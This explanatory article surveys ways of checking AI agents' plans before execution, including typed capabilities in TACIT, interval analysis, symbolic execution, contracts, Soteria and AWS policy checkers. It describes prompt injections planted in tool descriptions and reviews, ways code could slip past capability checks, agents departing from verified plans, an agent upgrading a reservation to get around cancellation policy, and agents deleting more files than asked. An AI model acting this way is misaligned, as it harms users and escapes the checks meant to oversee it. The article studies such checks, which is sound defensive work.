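The file capability is valid only inside the braces. The block can return the text of `march.txt`, but it can't return a function that would open the file later, because that function's type would have to mention a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. During the experiments, the compiler rejected an agent's code for a similar mistake, trying to return a list of file handles.

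These guarantees hold only if the compiler tracks every capability. Full Scala has features that can hide capabilities from the compiler, such as a type cast that relabels a printing function as pure. TACIT compiles agents' code in safe mode, a subset of the language without these features. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, code in this subset can't use unchecked casts, unchecked pattern matches, unsafe capture operations, annotations that turn off checks, or reflection. The compiler must also track capabilities and changes to data throughout, and the code can use global objects only if they are safe. Safe mode still allows recursion, so a plan that passes the checks may run forever.

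Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model, the agent's code and everything the agent reads as untrusted. They put four components in the trusted base:

- the Scala compiler, including capture checking and safe mode
- the capability library
- the runtime that executes the compiled code
- the second language model, if the user has one

A programmer can add to this list by marking a library module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions. The programmer then has to verify that the module is safe, because the compiler doesn't check it.

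The compiler may be the most doubtful item. Xu and colleagues report several soundness problems in an earlier version of capture checking. They designed a new theory and proved it sound with the proof assistant Lean, but the proof covers a small mathematical language, not the Scala compiler. Odersky and colleagues say safe mode needs a further soundness argument. Scala's introduction to capture checking calls the feature "highly experimental and unstable".

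TACIT itself initially relied on a weaker check. It enforced safe mode by searching the code for forbidden patterns, according to the project's March 2026 documentation (lampepfl's *TACIT*). Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of newer documentation, lists the compiler's own safe mode as on by default.

### What the experiments found

In their main safety test, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project containing passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or gave a false reason for needing them, such as an emergency password change. When TACIT wrapped the secrets, none appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials, whether the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. When the secrets were plain text, 98.5 percent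 of trials were secure with Sonnet and 91.6 percent with MiniMax.

The gap is small because the prompt injections rarely worked on these models. Without the wrapper, Sonnet resisted all 120 and MiniMax resisted all but three. The malicious requests worked more often, extracting secrets from Sonnet in two of 11 trials and from MiniMax in eight. Odersky and colleagues designed the test around the exact property the types are supposed to guarantee, so a perfect score mainly shows that the implementation had no obvious hole.

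The agents completed at least as many of the legitimate tasks with the wrapper as without it. Sonnet's success rate was 99.2 percent with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, and MiniMax's was 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it. The difference for Sonnet may be an artifact, since Sonnet often exceeded its time or turn limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

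Odersky and colleagues also compared typed Scala with ordinary tool calls on two standard benchmarks. In τ²-bench, agents handle simulated customer requests to an airline or a shop, and in SWE-bench Lite, they try to fix 300 real software bugs.

| Benchmark | Model | Success with tool calls | Success with typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
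| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The drop on SWE-bench Lite was five bugs out of 300. On τ²-bench, typed Scala did slightly better in every comparison, which Odersky and colleagues attribute to structured results and helpful compiler errors. Some of the gain may come from acting through code, as in the CodeAct experiments. The τ²-bench results are also weak evidence about capabilities, because the listed functions, such as one that cancels a reservation, don't take any. They do show that models can write acceptable Scala, even though little capture-checked code exists for them to learn from.

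Compiler errors caused little delay on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and domain, between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of code snippets needed another attempt, and those snippets needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. The compiler usually takes less than a second to check a snippet. Many errors had nothing to do with safety. Agents often forgot, for example, that Scala requires two dollar signs to print one inside certain strings. Unlike SPA, TACIT lets the agent read the error and try again, which is reasonable if the check is sound.

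Another test used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Girrens and Wang tested SPA. Across its four domains and two models, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks. In the exception, the user asked o4-mini-high to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counts such an attack as successful if the other hotel's name appears in the answer. The types allowed the quotation because the user was permitted to read the reviews, so the attack counted as a success mainly because of how AgentDojo scores answers.

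TACIT's success rates on AgentDojo are lower in some domains than those of CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks the origin of data while a plan runs. Odersky and colleagues describe the rates as comparable, but on office tasks with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 percent and CaMeL 81.4 percent. The experiment didn't test the same models without protection, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded otherwise.

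The banking domain also shows how much depends on the library. Its `sendMoney` function takes no capability, and the agent's instructions discuss where to put side effects inside `map`. The compiler appears to treat a payment there as pure. This lets an agent pay a bill it can't read, but it also keeps payments out of every capture set. TACIT's good results in this domain probably come from keeping hostile text away from the agent's model.

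### Whom, how much and how often

The invoice plan's type shows that the plan may pay but gives no details of the payments. A plan that pays 100 times in a loop has the same capture set as one that pays once, because the compiler counts the loop's body once, however often it runs. The plan that transfers the whole balance to a stranger also has an allowed type, as does one that pays the same invoice every minute.

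A narrower capability can enforce the missing rules. The user's software could keep `bank` to itself and give the plan an object of this class instead:

```
class SupplierPayments(bank: Bank^, approved: Set[String]):
  def pay(account: String, amount: Double): Unit =
    if approved.contains(account) && amount < 500 then
      bank.pay(account, amount)
```

The plan's capture set would then contain `payments` in place of `bank`. The class checks each account and amount at run time, and the compiler guarantees that the plan has no other way to pay. A reviewer can study these four lines once instead of looking for the same checks in every plan. The class would also have to keep a running count to limit the total or the number of payments. Scala's documentation sketches a similar wrapper that sends each email only after the user confirms it.

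`Classified` doesn't help with forged invoices. The newer documentation that Glama reproduces warns that the wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". An agent can wrap any text and write it over a protected file, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer, unless the administrator turns off such writes. SPA addresses this problem with integrity labels, but they make it reject many useful plans.

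Types can also be too broad to be informative. In Scala, `() => Unit` describes a function that may use any capability, so an agent could satisfy the compiler by writing that type for its whole plan. The user's software must therefore set the required type. Even an accurate type can cause a false alarm, because a plan that holds `bank` only to read the balance has the same type as one that makes payments.

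Some leaks don't involve a capability. A pure function can finish quickly if an invoice is for less than 250 euros and run for several seconds otherwise. An agent that measures the delay learns one bit. A whole number of euros below 512 fits in nine bits, so nine such measurements would reveal it. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees. Exceptions could also leak data. Scala doesn't track them in types because almost any operation can raise one, so TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap.

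The type system doesn't cover other programs either, so TACIT lets code start only the commands on a list. One example in the library's documentation allows `pip`, which installs Python packages, and `python`, so the agent could run any Python code without type checks. The agent's built-in tools also bypass the checks, so lampepfl recommends turning off the ones for files, web access and shell commands.

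### Permission flags

Many systems restrict code only while it runs. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser, gives a script no access to files, the network or other programs by default. The user grants access with flags when starting the script. For the invoice plan, the command could be:

```
deno run --allow-net=mail.example,model.example,bank.example pay.ts
```

This is easier to adopt than TACIT because it works with ordinary scripts and needs no special types. It also reliably stops the plan from contacting a fourth server. But like any dynamic check, it may catch a forbidden request only after some payments have gone through. A type checker rejects the plan before any payments go through, even if the forbidden line is in a branch that wouldn't run this week.

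Flags also normally apply to the whole script. Once the invoice plan has permission to contact the mail server, every function in it, including library code, can use that permission. The script can read a confidential message and send it to a stranger without exceeding its permissions, since both steps use the same permitted server. Odersky and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes, where an agent may have one legitimate connection to a private file and another to its cloud model. A capture set can deny network access to a particular function, such as the one that reads the confidential message.

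Run-time checks are still necessary for anything that isn't known in advance. In TACIT, the types show that a piece of code has network access, but the library checks each address against the permitted list when the code makes a request. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* recommends combining compile-time restrictions with a sandbox. An operating-system sandbox would also cover the external commands that TACIT's compiler can't check.

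## Analysing and proving scripts before they run

If the capability is narrow enough, a compiler can confirm that the invoice plan pays only through an object that compares each amount with 500. But the object makes that comparison only when the plan tries to pay. Other software can work out from the script's text, before the first payment, which amounts could reach the bank.

### Running a script on intervals

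Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and the simplest useful sets are intervals. The analyzer gives each numeric variable an interval containing every value it could have, then updates these intervals as it goes through the script line by line.

Suppose all amounts are whole euros. The language model could return any number, so after the extraction `bill.amount` can range from minus infinity to infinity. Inside the branch `if bill.amount < 500`, the analyzer keeps only values up to 499, which confirms that no single payment can reach 500 euros.

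The interval also contains −200, which a human reader could easily overlook. A supplier that owes the user money may send a credit note for −200 euros, and the script would pass that amount to `bank.pay`. Changing the test to `0 < bill.amount < 500` narrows the interval to between 1 and 499.

The weekly total is harder, because it builds up over a loop. Suppose the script keeps track of it:

```
total = 0
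for message in invoices:
    bill = model.extract(message, fields=["account", "amount"])
    if 0 < bill.amount < 500:
        bank.pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
        total = total + bill.amount
```

Before the loop, `total` is exactly 0. After the first pass it is between 1 and 499 if the script paid, and still 0 if it didn't. The analyzer has to cover both cases, so it joins the two intervals into the smallest interval that contains them:

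```
join([a, b], [c, d]) = [min(a, c), max(b, d)]
```

Here the result is 0 to 499. Joining can add values that no run produces, which is a common cause of false alarms. If the script paid only bills between 400 and 499 euros, the join after one pass would still be 0 to 499, and the analyzer would treat a total of 250 as possible.

After the second pass the interval is 0 to 998, and after the third it is 0 to 1,497. The analyzer could go on forever, since the script doesn't limit the number of invoices. Widening prevents this. If a bound has moved from one pass to the next, the analyzer replaces it with infinity. The lower bound has stayed at 0, so the interval becomes 0 to infinity. Another pass doesn't change it, which means it covers an inbox of any size. The analyzer therefore rejects the plan under a weekly cap of 2,000 euros, as any sound check of this script must.

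An agent could repair the plan by checking the new total before each payment:

```
    if 0 < bill.amount < 500:
        new_total = total + bill.amount
        if new_total <= 2000:
            bank.pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
            total = new_total
```

No run can now spend more than 2,000 euros, but the widening just described still gives `total` an upper bound of infinity. When the script skips a payment, `total` keeps its old interval, including the infinity that the widening introduced. Many analyzers avoid this by trying constants from the program as bounds, here 500 and 2,000, before they use infinity. With an interval of 0 to 2,000, the next pass adds nothing, so the analyzer can accept the plan.

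### Running a script on unknowns

An interval analyzer can reject a plan without showing a mailbox that would cause trouble, but symbolic execution can supply one. It runs the program on unknown values and collects the conditions that lead to each path. If the first invoice has the unknown amount `a1`, the test splits the run into a path where the script pays it and a path where it doesn't. The second invoice splits each of those paths again. With *k* invoices there are 2^*k* paths, or eight for three invoices and over a billion for 30.

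Suppose the user's budget is 1,000 euros and the script has no check on the total. For the path that pays three invoices, the symbolic execution engine gives these conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them (companies also use solvers to check access permissions):

```
0 < a1 < 500
0 < a2 < 500
0 < a3 < 500
a1 + a2 + a3 > 1000
```

Three payments of 499 euros satisfy all four conditions and total 1,497 euros. The solver can prove that no such values exist on the other seven paths, because two payments total at most 998 euros. A reviewer who sees "three invoices for 499 euros" will understand the problem immediately.

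However, the engine has to stop after some number of invoices. If it had stopped after two, it would have found nothing wrong. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) notes that static analysis tools often over-approximate or under-approximate a program's behavior. The interval analyzer over-approximates, so it can raise false alarms, while an engine that stops early under-approximates and can miss violations.

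Symbolic execution is a standard way to find bugs. The analyzer that comes with the Clang compiler uses it on C, C++ and Objective-C programs, according to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024).

### Shell scripts

Coding agents often act by writing commands for the Unix shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Shell scripts are unusually hard to analyze because most lines start another program, and the script's text doesn't show what that program does.

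In 2015, a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store, deleted users' files. The script worked out which folder it was in, stored the folder's name in a variable and later emptied the folder with this command:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If someone started the script from inside its own folder without giving a path, the first step failed and left `STEAMROOT` empty. The command then became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the computer that the user is allowed to delete.

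In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe SaSh, a symbolic execution system that finds this bug. SaSh represents the file system as a map that marks each path as a file, a directory, deleted or unknown. When it reaches the `cd` command that should enter the script's folder, it splits the run into two cases. In one, the command succeeds and `STEAMROOT` holds the folder's name, and in the other, it fails and `STEAMROOT` is empty. At the `rm` command, SaSh looks up a description of what `rm` does and uses a solver to check whether the deleted paths could include a critical folder. The solver finds that they could when `STEAMROOT` is empty.

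The real updater has 450 lines, with 83 explicit branching points between the faulty assignment and the deletion. SaSh reports the bug in 4.8 seconds and no longer reports it once the script checks for an empty variable. ShellCheck, a popular tool that mainly looks for suspicious patterns in the text, warns about the script with or without that check. It also misses the bug if the final slash is in the assignment instead of the `rm` command.

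SaSh looks for eight classes of misbehavior, including deleting critical folders, moving two files to the same name so that the second overwrites the first, and reading a file that the script has already deleted. On 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115 of the bugs and ShellCheck found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected scripts. But Lazarek and colleagues derived the eight classes from the same benchmark, so the score somewhat overstates how well SaSh works. Better evidence is that SaSh also led to 70 new bug reports in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes.

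SaSh is not sound, and Lazarek and colleagues didn't try to make it so. SaSh assumes that each command succeeds or fails as a whole, and it explores failures only where the script branches on them. It also ignores malicious uses. For example, someone could start the Steam updater in a way that makes it delete `/home`, but warning about such cases would mean warning about most uses of `rm`. Ignoring malicious uses is sensible for finding honest mistakes, but it is a poor choice for checking scripts from an agent that may have followed an attacker's instructions.

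Every external command also needs a description. *Caruca* (2025) describes a system that derives a command's preconditions and postconditions by running it, recording its requests to the operating system, and comparing the file system before and after. A description made this way can omit behavior that didn't occur in any of the recorded runs.

SaSh's benchmark came from sources such as Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Debian bug tracker, so it doesn't show how well the method works on agents' commands. *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, describes how Claude Code blanked one of Meijer's source files with a Perl command. This case would be difficult because a description of the `perl` command can include little more than the fact that it runs whatever program it receives. To predict the damage,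 an analyzer would also have to understand the Perl program.

### Contracts and frame conditions

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposes that agents write workflows in a format that is easier to check. As in SPA, the model writes the whole workflow in JSON before it sees any data. Each step contains a function, its arguments, the next step and a name for the result. Software runs the workflow only after verifying it against rules the model did not help write.

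One such rule limits where data can flow. In Meijer's example, a mail tool's description contains a hidden instruction to send summaries of all emails to an outsider, and the model adds that step to its workflow. The rule treats fetched mail as a source and the body of an outgoing email as a sink, and forbids any path from source to sink if the recipient is outside the company. Existing tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep can search a program for such paths. In the invoice plan, mailbox data does reach `mail.send`, but the recipient is always the user, so the plan passes.

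Rules like this are easy to get slightly wrong. In Meijer's article, the JSON workflow calls `fetch_mail` while the rule refers to `fetch_email`. A checker that compared the names literally would find no source in the workflow and approve it despite the leak.

For other properties, a verifier can use contracts. A contract states what must be true before a tool call (the precondition) and what will be true after it (the postcondition). Suppose the precondition of `bank.pay` is that the amount is between 1 and 499. The verifier finds the script's only call to `bank.pay` and checks whether the tests leading to it guarantee the precondition. The test `0 < bill.amount < 500` does, but the original test allows −200, which the verifier can report as a counterexample.

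To prove something about a loop, a verifier needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For the script that keeps a running total, a useful invariant is:

```
0 <= total <= 499 * number_of_payments
```

Both numbers start at zero. A pass that pays a bill adds one payment and at most 499 euros, and any other pass changes neither number. The statement therefore holds for every inbox, and the verifier doesn't have to list any paths. If the plan also stops after four payments, it can't spend more than 1,996 euros. Interval analysis can't express this connection between the total and the number of payments.

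Someone has to think of the invariant, and language models increasingly can. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a system in which a model writes such annotations, produced correct proofs for 86 percent of a standard test set.

A bad plan can still be proved correct if the postcondition is careless. Meijer gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. To use one step instead of two, the model calls `delete_file` with the pattern `*.txt`, which deletes every text file in the folder. The specification requires only that `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` be gone at the end, so this workflow satisfies it.

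The specification lacks a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. With frame conditions, the two contracts would be:

```
delete_file(pattern)
    ensures: every file matching the pattern is gone
    ensures: every other file is unchanged

workflow
    ensures: foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
    ensures: every other file is unchanged
```

Meijer adds the new frame condition only to the contract for `delete_file` and says that the `*.txt` workflow then fails. Strictly, the workflow needs its own frame condition too, because deleting all the text files still achieves its original goal. The tool needs one because the verifier otherwise can't prove that deleting `foo.txt` leaves `notes.txt` in place, so it would have to reject the harmless workflow along with the bad one.

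The invoice plan has a similar problem. A plan that pays each invoice under 500 euros twice, and the 730-euro one as well, would achieve the goal "Every invoice under 500 euros has been paid". The specification should instead require exactly one payment for each invoice under 500 euros and no other payments.

Meijer argues that static verification makes violations impossible and rollbacks unnecessary, but like any check, it depends on the written rules and tool descriptions. Meijer also accepts that some checks can only be done when the program runs. The article presents a design with worked examples but reports no experiments.

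### Proofs supplied by the agent

Meijer wants the agent itself to prove that its plan is safe. This idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. Whoever writes a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from an accepted rule. A small, simple program can do this, and it rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it or how.

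The write-up by AI Engineer shows how this could work for an agent, using the proof assistant Lean. In its example, a plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The rules for proving that a plan deletes nothing cover only finishing and reading. A plan that reads a file can be proved safe in this sense only if the rest of the plan can be too, for every possible content of the file. An agent can still write a plan that deletes a file, but it cannot prove that plan acceptable, and the interpreter runs only plans that come with a proof.

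For the invoice plan, the user's software could add a rule that a payment is acceptable if the agent proves the amount is between 1 and 499. The proof would be short, because the script checks this range just before paying.

### How Soteria checks a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent supplies only the plan, and Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney used, searches for the proof. This is easier for the agent than also writing the proof, but it puts Dafny and its solver in the trusted base.

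Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems, which are graphs of states connected by arrows. Each arrow performs at most one action and can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far. Some final states mean success, while others mean that the agent has stopped because it can't safely continue. For a single invoice, a simplified plan could be:

```
EXTRACT:  bill = model call, ensuring amount > 0    -> CHECK
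CHECK:    if bill.amount < 500                      -> PAY
          if bill.amount >= 500                     -> SKIPPED
PAY:      bank.pay(bill.account, bill.amount)       -> PAID
```

For each state, Soteria computes a formula describing everything that must be true when a run gets there. It works forward from the start:

```
known(next) = known(current) and guard and what the action guarantees
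```

In this plan, the formula at `CHECK` is `amount > 0`, and the formula at `PAY` is `amount > 0 and amount < 500`. If several arrows lead to the same state, Soteria combines their formulas with "or". This is more precise than joining intervals, which would turn "0, or between 400 and 499" into "between 0 and 499".

Soteria then performs three checks:

1. **Tool contracts.** The formula at each call must imply the tool's precondition. The formula at `PAY` implies that the amount is between 1 and 499, so the payment passes.
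2. **Progress.** Some run must be able to reach every state, and at least one guard must be true whenever a run has to choose. If the planner had written `> 500` for the second guard, an invoice for exactly 500 euros would leave the plan stuck at `CHECK`.
3. **Policy.** Every complete run must obey the rules about sequences of calls. For this check, Soteria adds a log of the relevant calls, with their order, arguments and results, and a record of which tool results each variable depends on. These exist only in the proof.

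Suppose the policy requires a successful supplier check on the same account before every payment. The log on the path to `PAID` would contain a payment but no supplier check, so Dafny would reject the plan before any tool runs. In an example from He and colleagues, an airline agent cancels a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already taken one of the flights.

The dependency record is fairly coarse, since it identifies which tool produced a value but not which call. If the amount came from one invoice and the account from another, both would count as coming from the extraction tool, so the policy would need a separate rule requiring them to come from the same invoice.

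Soteria also rejects plans whose arrows form a cycle, so the invoice plan would instead use the language's `for_each` action, which applies an operation to every item in a list. For standard procedures such as refunds, the planner can call sub-plans that Soteria has already verified, and the proof then relies only on each sub-plan's contract. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 passed without them.

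If a plan fails a check, the planner receives an explanation and can try again up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. A language model then carries out the task with the plan as a guide, but it can call tools that the plan doesn't mention. A run-time monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the same contracts and rules and blocks any that would break them. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the steps of a fully verified plan.

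### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files and documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three systems that check each call during the run, one using a language model as judge and two using formal rules. Soteria had no violations on any benchmark with any of the four models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, with the best alternative's result in parentheses.

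| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

On retail tasks, the unguarded Opus agent often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of acting. The plan specified which action the agent should take and when.

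These scores count a task as failed if the agent broke any rule, even a minor one. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read every file back after writing it. If violations don't count as failures, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2 percent of the Toolathlon tasks, compared with 18.6 percent for Soteria, and Haiku also completed more tasks unguarded. Someone who doesn't care about reading files back may prefer the unguarded agent.

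The main results also come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the best rival 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while the rival averaged 4.4 per run.

It would be easy to credit the proofs for this record, but most of the credit belongs to the monitor. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

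| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| With static verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| With the run-time monitor as well | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Static verification alone prevented only three violations with each model. Since nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, most of the 12 remaining violations presumably happened because the model departed from its plan. The ablation is strong evidence against verifying a plan and then letting the agent depart from it. It doesn't include strict mode, so it shows little about how well verification works when the agent has to run exactly the plan that passed.

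The monitor's perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same specifications that the monitor enforces. A language model drafted these specifications from each benchmark's policy documents and tool descriptions. He and colleagues then spent a few hours per benchmark reviewing them and ended up with 98 formulas. They also corrected mistakes and added missing rules while auditing the results. Zero violations therefore means that the agents obeyed the final formulas, but not necessarily that they followed the airline's policy.

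In one example from He and colleagues, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the customer could cancel it, a workaround they say the policy doesn't permit. Their formula for cancellations requires an earlier lookup showing that the reservation qualifies, for instance because it is in business class. As printed, the formula seems to allow the same workaround if the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade.

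### Plans of realistic size

Soteria's verified airline plans had a median of eight states with sub-plans, which is typical of the field. A review by Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies it reviewed demonstrated model checking on jobs like the software repairs in SWE-bench, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. The review doesn't cover Soteria, and a repeat of its search found ten eligible earlier papers that the first had missed, so its claims about what nobody has done are not conclusive.

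AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, so a graph's size isn't necessarily an obstacle. It found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows, and 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. But static tools like this need a finite graph that exists before the run, while most deployed agents choose their steps as results come in. Model checkers also face the same exponential growth in possible states that makes programs with finite memory hard to check.

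Dantas and colleagues consider specifications the main bottleneck. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1 percent of its translations were syntactically valid, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. Newer models probably do better, although some of GPT-5's translations also missed part of the intended meaning in tests by Ramani and colleagues.

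## Automated checks of access policies

Formal verification of agents' plans is still mostly a research topic, but Amazon has for years put formal verification to a narrower use, checking access policies. These policies are rules about who may do what to which resource, such as which employees may read a company's stored files. Amazon's software proves statements about its customers' policies many times a day, and the company now also applies such policies to agents' tool calls.

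### How people misread policies

In Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy consists of statements that each allow or deny certain requests. A statement names the users or programs, actions and resources it covers, and it can add conditions, such as the network a request must come from. AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

These rules are simple, but people easily misjudge how several statements combine. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the example of a university course with its files in a folder called `cs240`. Slightly simplified, the policy is:

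```
allow  everyone  to read  cs240/*
deny   students  to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. A reviewer who checks whether students can open the exam answers will find that they can't. But "everyone" includes people outside the university, so a stranger can download the answers. Students can also read every other file in the folder, such as a class roster.

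Conditions can also be misleading. Another of their examples is a message queue that should accept messages from only one source. The condition `ArnEquals` enforces this, but `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` is also true for a request that names no source, so anyone can send messages. Some customers had written scripts that search policies for suspicious wildcards, but these scripts can't distinguish the two policies, because both contain the same wildcards.

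### Comparing policies with a solver

Backes and colleagues built a tool called Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The formula joins the "allow" statements with "or" and adds "and not" for each "deny" statement. To compare two policies, Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that one allows and the other doesn't.

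Suppose an old rule allows payments under 500 euros and someone replaces it with a rule that allows payments up to 500 euros. The solver searches for an amount that satisfies both of these conditions:

```
amount <= 500            (the new rule allows it)
not (amount < 500)       (the old rule doesn't)
```

The only solution is 500. In the other direction, the new rule allows every payment under 500 euros, so it is strictly more permissive. Testing both rules on the invoices for 80, 310 and 730 euros would not have revealed the difference. The solver can't determine which rule the user wants, but any user can answer the question "May the agent pay a bill for exactly 500 euros?"

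In 2018, Zelkova compared two policies and reported only whether the first was more permissive than the second, less permissive, equivalent, or none of these. Showing the user a concrete request was still future work.

A security standard can be written as a policy, so nobody has to learn a separate logical notation to specify it. In the university example, the administrator could write a standard that allows reading files only from the university's own network and doesn't restrict any other action. Zelkova then checks that a policy allows nothing that the standard forbids.

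Checking a policy is PSPACE-complete in the worst case because of the wildcards, which makes it as hard as predicting an agent with bounded memory. Most real policies are far easier to check. In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. Backes and colleagues had to add their own solver because two leading ones couldn't determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, since anything that starts with "ab" also starts with "a". Their solver was the fastest in only 525 of two million checks, but at Amazon's scale such rare cases come up regularly. If every solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

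### From storage to whole organizations

Amazon's first wide use of Zelkova was to find stored files that were open to the public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that Amazon wanted one definition of "public" that needs no information from the customer, so that protection takes a single click. Roughly, a policy is public if it grants access beyond a small set of accounts, networks or users that it names.

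IAM Access Analyzer, another service built on Zelkova, lists the outsiders who have access to a customer's resources, and the customer decides whether each case is intended. Judging each case is much easier than writing a specification in advance. In June 2025, Amazon extended the lists to access within an organization, according to Patel and Ivanou's *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access findings*. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes how customers who already have a standard in mind can use it to block policies before they take effect.

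Published usage figures for Amazon's tools count different things. In 2018, Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion daily calls to one solver, cvc5, across several Amazon products. In 2026, Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reported billions of queries a day across all of the Automated Reasoning Group's services. Applying a policy to a single request doesn't need a solver, and Amazon's authorization engine does that more than a billion times per second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*.

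None of these figures measures how many mistakes the checks prevented, and all of them appear to come from Amazon. The software company Stedi has used the method independently. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the company built on Microsoft's solver Z3 to prove that its employees can't access customers' data.

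### Cedar

Zelkova had to cope with a policy language that already existed. Amazon later designed a new one, Cedar, with analysis in mind. These two Cedar rules could govern a payment service:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 0 && context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource.approved };
```

The `permit` rule allows payments from 1 to 499 euros, if amounts are in whole euros. The resource is the account that receives the money, and the `forbid` rule blocks payments to accounts that the user hasn't approved. As in AWS policies, Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides a `permit` rule.

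*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy language that omits some features so that it stays easy to analyze. Cedar rules can't change anything and have no general loops. They can add and subtract numbers but can multiply only by a constant. They can test whether a list contains an item but can't add up the items in a list.

Because Cedar is less expressive than an ordinary programming language, software can translate questions about its policies into formulas that a solver can always decide, at least in principle. If two sets of policies give different answers to some request, the analysis finds such a request, and it raises no false alarms. No analysis can do this for every ordinary program. On the policies of three sample applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

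Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, which can surprise people. Suppose the payment service has no record of a stranger's account. Reading `resource.approved` then fails, Cedar skips the prohibition, and the `permit` rule lets the payment through. A validator catches many such errors in advance, including misspelled names, but its guarantee assumes that the service has a record of every account involved. It is safer to put `resource.approved` in the `permit` rule as an extra condition, because an error there leads to a refusal.

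### Connecting the proofs to the production code

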